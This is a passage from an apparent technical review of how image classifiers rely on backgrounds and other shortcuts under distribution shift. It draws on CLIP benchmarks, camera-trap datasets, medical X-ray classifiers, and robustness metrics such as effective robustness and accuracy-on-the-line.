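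| Model and training data | Easier backgrounds (%) | Harder backgrounds (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, LAION400M (used to choose the groups) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP B/32, LAION2B | 72.94 | 48.74 | 24.20 |
| CLIP L/14, LAION2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| CLIP bigG/14, LAION2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| CLIP L/14, DataComp1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
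| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and cleaner data such as DataComp1B reduce the problem, while more data alone does not. The accuracy drops do shrink in percentage points, and the larger models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of background. But in every row, the error rate on the harder backgrounds is still between 1.7 and 1.9 times the rate on the easier ones. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for a measure that allows for differences in ordinary accuracy, so the amount of progress depends on the measure used.

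They also found that ImageNet networks often lost less accuracy than CLIP models. They acknowledge that this comparison is biased against CLIP, because they selected the photographs using a CLIP model's errors. A set selected using an ImageNet network's errors might well give the opposite result.

A smaller experiment by the same group shows that further training can easily create a shortcut. They placed objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, with each class on its own colour 80 percent of the time. Without further training, a CLIP model scored 69.7 percent with the usual colours and 68.3 percent after the colours changed. After ordinary training on the coloured pictures, it scored 94.4 percent with the usual colours and 5.3 percent after they changed.

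### Are the CounterAnimal errors about backgrounds?

Ice bears on grass may also differ from those on snow in pose, distance or lighting, so a fall in accuracy does not show which difference caused it. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tried to find the cause by locating the part of each picture that a CLIP model's answer depended on. Their method groups similar patches, hides one group at a time, and measures how much the match between picture and answer weakens. They count an error as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

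The CLIP model examined got 32.1 percent of the easier CounterAnimal photographs wrong and 46.6 percent of the harder ones. The background caused only 6.23 percent of the errors on the easier photographs and 7.26 percent of those on the harder ones. These errors affected about 2.0 percent of all the easier photographs and 3.4 percent of all the harder ones, so they would explain less than 1.5 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

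This is a serious challenge to the usual reading of CounterAnimal, but the method may count too few background errors. Suppose a photo of a jaguar matches "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and dry grass in the background raises the "cheetah" score just enough to change the model's answer. The cat would still account for most of the match with "cheetah", so Agarwal and colleagues would class the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though a different background would have prevented it. Settling such cases requires changing the background while keeping the animal the same.

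Agarwal and colleagues also swapped backgrounds to build a test set called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 different settings. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6 percent of the total, more than twice the share in CounterAnimal. Part of the drop may come from the editing model, which can change details of the object when it replaces the background.

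When Agarwal and colleagues varied the scale of the objects, the share of errors caused by the background roughly doubled for most of the 18 CLIP-type models they compared, and reached 50.7 percent for one. A small object gives the model less information, so the background has more influence on the prediction.

### Good features, wrong answer

A CLIP model can fail on an unusual background even when it would recognize the object by itself. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, asked CLIP to tell spiders from crabs. It correctly labelled only about 42 percent of spiders on beaches. When they removed the beach, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The model had the information it needed, but the background outweighed it. Johansson and colleagues' refitted digit networks gave a similar result.

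Roder and Schweighofer's zero-shot tests on Waterbirds fit this account. A CLIP model of the largest size in the CounterAnimal table had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5 percent, slightly below that of a ResNet50 trained without counterexamples. The term "waterbird" may partly explain the low accuracy, since it is unusual in captions and contains the word "water". On Spawrious, where the classes were dog breeds, the same model's zero-shot worst-group accuracy was at least 79.6 percent on all six splits.

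Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, made better use of such features. In models like CLIP, the list of numbers that represents a scene is roughly the sum of one part for the object and one for the background. Zaazou and Thomas used this property and synthetic pictures to train representations that ignore the background, and exceeded 90 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any counterexamples. Two quite different methods have now nearly solved Waterbirds.

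### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer vision-language models connect an image network to a language model, so a user can tell them what to look at. When Roder and Schweighofer told one such model, Qwen3-VL, to classify the birds and ignore the background, it reached 70.6 percent accuracy in the worst group. Its performance dropped considerably without that instruction, so the model can discount the background but does not reliably do so unprompted.

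*ORIC* (2026), a benchmark of 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 photographs, tests whether such models notice objects in unlikely places and correctly report that likely objects are absent. GPT-5 overlooked a train in an office in one example and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field in another. Overall, it found 71 percent of the unexpected objects and correctly rejected 89 percent of the absent ones. Qwen3-VL did about as well, and further training on only 600 similar questions raised its combined score from 79.55 to 82.79.

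Object size also makes these questions difficult. The method for choosing unexpected objects tends to select those that cover less of the picture, and GPT-5 missed small objects more often than large ones. But it also found a smaller share of objects of every size than in an older benchmark with more ordinary combinations, including 84 percent of large objects compared with 94 percent in the older benchmark.

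Models can also make the opposite error and name an object when only its usual background is present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model that did this in 56 to 65 percent of such pictures. Training designed to weaken the association between objects and backgrounds cut the rate to between 12 and 23 percent.

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) used generated pictures that break expectations, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom or a black banana. GPT-4.1 scored 60.03 percent on these pictures, and people scored 96.04 percent. A picture counts as correct only if the model answers all six questions about it correctly. On ordinary pictures, GPT-4.1 scored 86.08 percent. If errors on the six questions were independent, its scores would mean about 92 percent per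 question on the unusual pictures and 97.5 percent on the ordinary ones. Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier unusual pictures, and GPT-4.1 scored 62.30 percent on them.

None of these tests includes the strongest multimodal models of late 2026. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and models of similar age, and *ORIC* tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Current systems may well do much better, so these scores should not be used as estimates of their accuracy. The tests do establish that training on web-scale data did not by itself remove the problem from models that already did very well on ordinary pictures.

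### When the background is good evidence

Many people argue that a classifier should use the background, as people do. A blurred shape on the open sea, for example, is more likely to be a ship than a car. Xiao and colleagues found that a network classified about 35 percent of the test images in ImageNet-9 correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. Some of those failures must come from objects being cut out crudely, but the background clearly helped.

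A little arithmetic shows when it should. If object and background are independent once the class is known, and both classes are equally common, the odds multiply:

odds of the class = odds from the object × odds from the background

In the Waterbirds training set, 95 percent of waterbirds and 5 percent of landbirds are on water, so a water background gives odds of 19 to 1 for a waterbird. If the bird itself looks like a landbird, with odds of 10 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 10 for a waterbird. "Waterbird" is then the best answer for images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set.

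The 19 to 1 odds are useful only while the mix of birds and backgrounds stays the same. If both kinds of bird become equally common on water, the correct odds from the background are 1 to 1 and the right answer is "landbird". The classifier cannot tell from the image that the mix has changed. This kind of change can happen when a camera trap is moved to a new forest or a diagnostic program to a new hospital.

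The objection also fails when the object is clearly visible, because strong evidence from the object should outweigh even a very unusual background, as it does for people. CLIP labelled nine in ten spiders correctly without the beach background and fewer than half with it, which is hard to defend as a sensible use of context. Lynch and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that context is not always harmful, but consider it harmful when the background alone triggers a label although the object is absent.

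Training on random backgrounds made Xiao and colleagues' network less sensitive to background changes but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. Such training is therefore worthwhile when people cannot predict where future photographs will come from, but not when they will be sorting more photographs from the same source.

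## Failures observed outside the laboratory

Ecologists routinely set up cameras in new valleys, and hospitals routinely install classifiers at new sites. Accuracy often falls when they do, but the background is only one of several things that change with the location.

### Wildlife cameras at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Its background changes little from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the moment or the angle. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network to choose among 15 kinds of animal, using pictures from ten cameras. They then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras. The table leaves out pictures without an animal.

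| Input to the network | Same cameras: error (%) | New cameras: error (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 | 2.2 |
| Animal cropped from the picture | 8.14 | 19.56 | 2.4 |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in each burst | 7.06 | 15.77 | 2.2 |

Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the difference between old and new cameras from 22 points to 11. The difference should have nearly disappeared if the scenery around the animal were the only cause. A cropped picture still shows some grass between the legs, and cropping doesn't change the lighting, the camera or the animal's pose. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which lowered errors at the old cameras too, so the 11-point reduction doesn't measure the background's effect alone.

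Beery and colleagues checked whether the new cameras had a harder mix of species and found that the overall mix was similar. Training on all the pictures from each training camera, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference. The researchers then adapted Ganin and Lempitsky's domain-adversarial training to many locations, but it did no better than ordinary training.

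By one estimate, a classifier needs about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the error rate at new cameras that it reaches with 500 examples at cameras used in training. The estimate comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points, so the factor of twenty is rough.

The ability to find animals transferred to new cameras much better than the ability to identify them. A network that only located animals scored about 77 on a standard measure of detection at the old cameras and about 71 at the new ones. When it could use a whole burst of pictures, the two scores were almost equal. Many current systems therefore use one general program to find the animal and a regional one to identify it. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes this arrangement but calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on such a system.

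### iWildCam and its successors

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps. Its main score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the precision P (the share of the network's "zebra" answers that are right) with the recall R (the share of zebras it finds):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

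Macro F1 averages this over all species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. A ResNet50 with ordinary training gave these results:

| Test pictures | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known cameras | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| New cameras, test set | 31.0 | 71.6 |
| New cameras, validation set | 37.4 | 62.7 |

Macro F1 fell by 16 points between the known cameras and the test set, but accuracy fell by only 4. Of the two groups of new cameras, one has the higher macro F1 and the other the higher accuracy, although Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the groups at random. They attribute this to differences in species and in the proportion of empty pictures. Any single figure for the drop in performance at a new location therefore partly reflects which animals happened to appear there.

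Every camera in such a collection has its own background and its own mix of animals. If one hillside mostly has coyotes, the hillside predicts "coyote" in training. With new cameras, the backgrounds are unfamiliar, and the network may also have used the old backgrounds as shortcuts. MNIST-M and Waterbirds test these two problems separately. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network tied particular species to particular places. Training methods designed for such shifts did not help much. Invariant risk minimization scored 15.1 and group DRO 23.9, both below ordinary training, and the best alternative reached 32.8.

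Larger pretrained networks have raised the score considerably. FLYP, a way of fine-tuning CLIP models, scores 46.0 in Wizwand's results list *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. *AutoFT* (2024) reports a score 6 points above FLYP's, which would be about 52. This exceeds the ResNet50's 47.0 at known cameras, but larger networks also do better at known cameras, so the gap between known and new cameras may remain.

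*Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) used a smaller CLIP model and raised the score from 35.21 to 39.22 by adjusting the network with a few unlabelled pictures from each new camera. Adding 1,264 labelled cameras to the training set also helped. Beery and colleagues had expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten locations. Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam.

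A classifier can score well on an ordinary test set and do worse in new places. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that a British classifier had a macro F1 of 0.990 on familiar data when trained on a tenth of the pictures, and 0.993 when trained on all of them. The released version was about 91 percent accurate on data from outside the training distribution.

### The same camera at a later date

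A camera's surroundings also change when nobody moves it. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of more than 800,000 species, and gave it a list of the species to expect at each site. Its accuracy exceeded 90 percent at 161 sites but was only 50 to 80 percent at another 162.

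Training the model further on labelled pictures from the site can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the method. Jeon and colleagues tested this at 20 sites chosen to cover the range of results. They trained on all the pictures up to a given date and tested on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8 to 53.2 percent. When they used a loss that corrects for rare species and a method that changes fewer weights, it rose to 82.2 percent. Training the same way on pictures from all periods, including the one tested, gave 90.4 percent.

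The remaining 8 points are the study's closest estimate of the loss from changing conditions. Vegetation, light and weather changed between periods, but so did the animals, and the model trained on all periods had more examples to learn from. Even after ordinary further training on all periods, the model did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 sites, so the passage of time cannot be the only difficulty. On average, two species accounted for about 71 percent of a site's pictures. The study is good evidence that accuracy varies widely in real use, but it does not isolate the background as the cause.

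### Pneumonia classifiers that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Of these, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

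A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Its AUC on images from Indiana was 0.815, so it performed about as well there as on images from its training sources taken separately. The combined figure was misleading because it made performance appear to fall on images from a new source.

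The difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals explains this result. Pneumonia appeared in the radiology reports for 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. That AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai (about 92 percent) and the share of other images that came from NIH (about 80 percent).

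A network can easily identify the source of an X-ray. One that Zech and colleagues trained for this task was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but it could also identify the source without them. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

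Another network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from those on the wards, who had pneumonia more often. The emergency department's scanner stored images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A digit classifier loses accuracy on reversed images if it wasn't trained on any, but here a network could use the reversal to help predict pneumonia.

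To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
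| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals alone. Indiana's X-rays were equally unfamiliar in all five cases, yet the network's performance barely dropped there when the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict the disease. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction, but the rise in the internal scores is clear.

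Networks may also do worse on unfamiliar images when they have no such shortcut. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.802 on that hospital's images and 0.717 on NIH's, while one trained on NIH's images scored 0.750 on NIH's and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. The two sources also differed in their patients and in how they assigned labels, so the X-rays' appearance is only one possible reason for the drops.

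When the cut-off was set to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases, the joint network also flagged 29 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test. On the X-rays from Indiana, it flagged 77 percent of those without pneumonia, which would make it nearly useless for screening. It did just as badly on the NIH images alone.

### COVID-19 classifiers and marks outside the lungs

Early COVID-19 classifiers could use an even stronger shortcut, because researchers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5. A network could therefore do well by telling children from adults.

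DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt typical classifiers to find out what they relied on in the images. Their first data set drew on 408 COVID-positive X-rays, many of them figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second drew on 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first set did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. If performance here means AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing, a nearly perfect classifier would drop to an AUC of about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first set, even though their positive and negative training cases came from the same region.

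To trace the cause, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. They then trained another pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive X-rays into convincing negative ones. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also altered the markers and borders.

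Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had a far smaller effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

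DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much performance, and so did the original networks when the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that the choice of network had a limited effect, whereas better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

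A test at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. The patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both data sets, so a network could use it in either one. The external score may therefore overstate how much the network had learned about the disease.

### A hospital change with a probable cause

Microscope slides are a rare case where researchers have a good idea of what changed. Koh and colleagues' Camelyon17 data contain about 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Average accuracy was 93.2 percent on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3 percent on images from the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its slides looked the most unusual. Differences in disease rates cannot explain the drop, because half of the images in each set contain a tumour.

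To test whether that hospital's tumours were simply harder to spot, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 percent, so much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. They cite earlier work that identified the chemical stain as the main difference between the hospitals and closed the gap on a related data set by varying the stain colours in training. Random recolouring had a similar effect on MNIST-M. But a stain colours the tumour as well as the tissue around it, so this is not a pure background effect either.

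### Why the background's share is rarely known

Pictures from a new place usually differ in camera, light and subjects as well as background. *WildIng* (2026) trains on pictures from the African savanna and tests on pictures from deserts and woodland in the United States. The species also differ, and the documentation of the American pictures does not specify the camera models. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the worst failures in new regions to the combination of changed backgrounds and unseen species.

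A change in class frequencies can lower accuracy substantially even if the classifier recognizes each class as well as before. Suppose a classifier gets 95 percent of common animals and 40 percent of rare ones right at every site. If common animals make up 90 percent of the pictures at the first site, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 percent. At a site where they make up half, it is 67.5 percent. This 22-point drop is as large as the one in Beery and colleagues' test with whole pictures. Their check of the species mix makes this an unlikely explanation for their result, but few field reports include such a check.

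A classifier's performance can drop even when the images come from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over different periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Field data provide realistic measurements of accuracy loss, but usually without a breakdown by cause. In MNIST-M, difference blending is the only change to each digit, so it must account for the whole drop in accuracy. However, practical tasks such as sorting mail don't involve reading digits blended into photographs, and the size of the drop can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a classifier will lose on camera images from a particular forest.

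Besides animals, camera traps record many empty frames, because wind or heat can trigger them. A researcher could paste the same animal into an empty frame from its own camera and into one from a new camera, matched for time of day. The difference in accuracy would come mainly from the background, since the animal, its pose and the crude pasting would be the same in both pictures.

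## What a score on a shifted test set measures

Researchers report robustness in several ways, and the choice can determine which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose two groups each try a remedy for the accuracy loss on MNIST-M. With ordinary training, the first group's network scores 56 percent on MNIST-M and the second group's scores 40 percent. Published source-only figures differ by more than this. With the remedies, the first group's classifier A scores 62 percent and the second group's classifier B scores 58 percent. In both groups, training on labelled MNIST-M images gives 96 percent, which is the ceiling.

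| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | 99.5 | 98.0 | A |
| Accuracy on MNIST-M (%) | 62 | 58 | A |
| Drop (points) | 37.5 | 40 | A |
| Ratio of error rates | 38/0.5 = 76 | 42/2 = 21 | B |
| Share of the gap to the ceiling | 6/40 = 15% | 18/56 = 32% | B |

B has the lower error ratio only because it misclassifies 200 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, compared with 50 for A. B closes more of the gap because its group started with a worse network. A is the better choice for reading MNIST-M digits.

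Making more mistakes on ordinary images can improve both a classifier's drop and its ratio. If B had scored 95 percent on MNIST, its drop would be 37 points, smaller than A's, even though its MNIST-M score would be the same. A program that guesses at random has a drop of 0 and a ratio of 1.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a measure that allows for ordinary accuracy. They start with two imaginary models. One scores 80 percent on ordinary images and 75 on shifted ones, and the other scores 90 and 76. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points instead of 5. To compare them, we need to know how well models with 80 or 90 percent ordinary accuracy usually do on the shifted images. Effective robustness is the difference from that expectation:

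ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the ordinary and shifted test sets, and β(x) is the accuracy expected on the shifted set for a model that scores x on the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 ImageNet models trained without any special attempt to make them robust.

A remedy can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets, so ρ is reported alongside relative robustness, the change in a model's shifted accuracy when the remedy is applied. The two measures can have opposite signs. In a test on nearly identical video frames, networks trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet50s among them scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted data than ResNet50s without that training.

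### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy reasonably well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal bell curve. This scale turns 50 percent into 0, 84.1 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2, so it stretches out differences near 100 percent. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

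A simple model shows how such a line can arise. A linear classifier for two classes gives each image a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. Suppose that scores, counted as positive when they favour the correct class, follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The accuracy is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. If a shift multiplies m by α and s by γ for every classifier, then

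probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7 percent ordinary accuracy has a probit of 2, which falls to 1.4 on the shifted data, equivalent to 91.9 percent accuracy. Another classifier with the same ordinary accuracy but 94 percent on the shifted data would have an effective robustness of 2.1 points, the difference between 94 and 91.9.

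The table gives R² for some of Miller and colleagues' fits, which is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Ordinary and shifted data | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a newly collected copy of its test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a newly collected copy of its test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with fog | 0.990 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
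| iWildCam, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On the Camelyon17 tissue images, accuracy on the training hospitals had no precise linear relationship with accuracy on the new hospital. Networks with 95 percent accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent on the new one, and averaging ten training runs of each design did not remove the variation.

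The theory may explain the poor fit with Gaussian noise. It predicts a line when the shifted images vary in the same directions as the ordinary ones, up to one overall scale factor. Ordinary photographs vary mostly in smooth patterns, but this noise varies equally in every direction. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

Models may rely on shortcuts even when their accuracies on ordinary and shifted test sets fall close to a line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted test sets and found groups of related images, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Pooling all the images had hidden this. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy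 on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears because many test sets don't change shortcuts in ways that harm the models relying on them. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noise in the training data can also reverse the relationship when images have many irrelevant features.

### Is there a line from MNIST to MNIST-M?

Nearly all the networks that researchers test on MNIST-M score about 99 percent on MNIST. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the best models miss only a few unusual digits, and that many people consider MNIST too easy for current research. With 10,000 test digits, the 95 percent margin of error on a score of 99 percent is about 0.2 points either way. Scores between 98.8 and 99.2 percent are therefore too close together to show whether MNIST and MNIST-M accuracy are linearly related.

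On such a plot, for example, Babaiee and colleagues' six runs would form a nearly vertical line, because they scored nearly the same on ordinary digits but very differently on inverted ones.

Weaker classifiers would spread the points out. Miller and colleagues found that networks trained on as little as 1 percent of CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as networks trained on all of it. A researcher could likewise train on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 MNIST digits and add some linear classifiers. But the theory gives little reason to expect a line to fit well. MNIST's three colour channels never differ, so MNIST has no colour variation to scale up, and MNIST-M adds a great deal of it. Miller and colleagues did not test MNIST-M. Until somebody establishes a line, β is unknown, and reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting an effective robustness.

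### From artificial shifts to natural ones

MNIST-M is an artificial shift, made by altering existing images. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such shifts carries over to unaltered photographs from new sources. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and compared the models' effective robustness on artificial changes with that on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to replicate the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial examples.

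Training on much more data helped most, but only a little. On ImageNetV2, the best model trained this way reduced the drop from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Some artificial remedies also helped. Two kinds of image alteration used together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Artificial changes can therefore help with a natural shift, but an average over many of them is a poor guide to which one will help.

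A large initial drop in accuracy doesn't mean that later models will improve slowly on the test. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet50 got wrong, so it is very hard for that network, and weaker models score close to guessing. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods on six data sets and trained more than 85,000 models. No method was best in every case. When the test images had properties absent from training, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on the artificial data sets, but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of artificial objects but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17. This is surprising, because earlier work had reduced the accuracy gap between hospitals by varying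 stain colours. A likely explanation is that real stains vary in only a few ways, while random colour changes produce many tissue images that no hospital would.

The score also depends on which label the classifier has to predict. On a set of coloured shapes, every method Wiles and colleagues tried predicted the colour of unfamiliar shapes perfectly, but predicting the shape was harder when the colour was unfamiliar.

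### The same shift, slightly stronger

A test set usually contains each shift at only one strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to MNIST at ten levels. They trained networks on clean digits and the weakest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 other methods, and then tested them on the remaining levels. The table shows results for four of the methods, using the networks that did best at level 4.

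| Method and network | Noise level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, small network | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary training, small network | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| VREx, small network | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary training, ResNet50 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| VREx, ResNet50 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

CAD and Mixup are nearly tied at level 4, but two levels later Mixup leads by more than 10 points. The choice of network matters even more. At level 4, VREx beats ordinary training by 12 points with the small network but trails it by 33 with the ResNet50. A researcher who tested only one network at one noise level could have concluded either that VREx helps or that it hurts.

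MNIST-M has the same limitation, but its strength is easy to vary. Multiply the patch by a constant c between 0 and 1 before taking the difference. At c = 0 the result is MNIST, and at c = 1 it is MNIST-M. The contrast at the edge of a fully white stroke becomes

255 − c(p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the patch values on either side of the edge. Neither value can exceed 255, so for c up to 0.5 the contrast can't be negative and the stroke never becomes darker than its surroundings. If accuracy falls sharply only above 0.5, reversed polarity is the likely reason. A steady fall from the start would point to texture or weaker contrast.

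### Several shifts and several shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can make a network depend more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this on both ImageNet and UrbanCars, an artificial dataset with two shortcuts. In the 8,000 UrbanCars training images, the background and a second object in the scene both help to predict the type of car, and all three are labelled. A method that stops the network from using the background can leave it relying more on the second object. The network would then score better when the background changes but worse when the second object changes, and a test that changes only the background would miss the loss.

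*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, many of which combined two or three shifts. Combinations were usually harder than single shifts. Shortcuts were the hardest kind of shift, and adding another shift to a shortcut hardly lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with others, a more encouraging result than those of Taori and colleagues and Wiles and colleagues.

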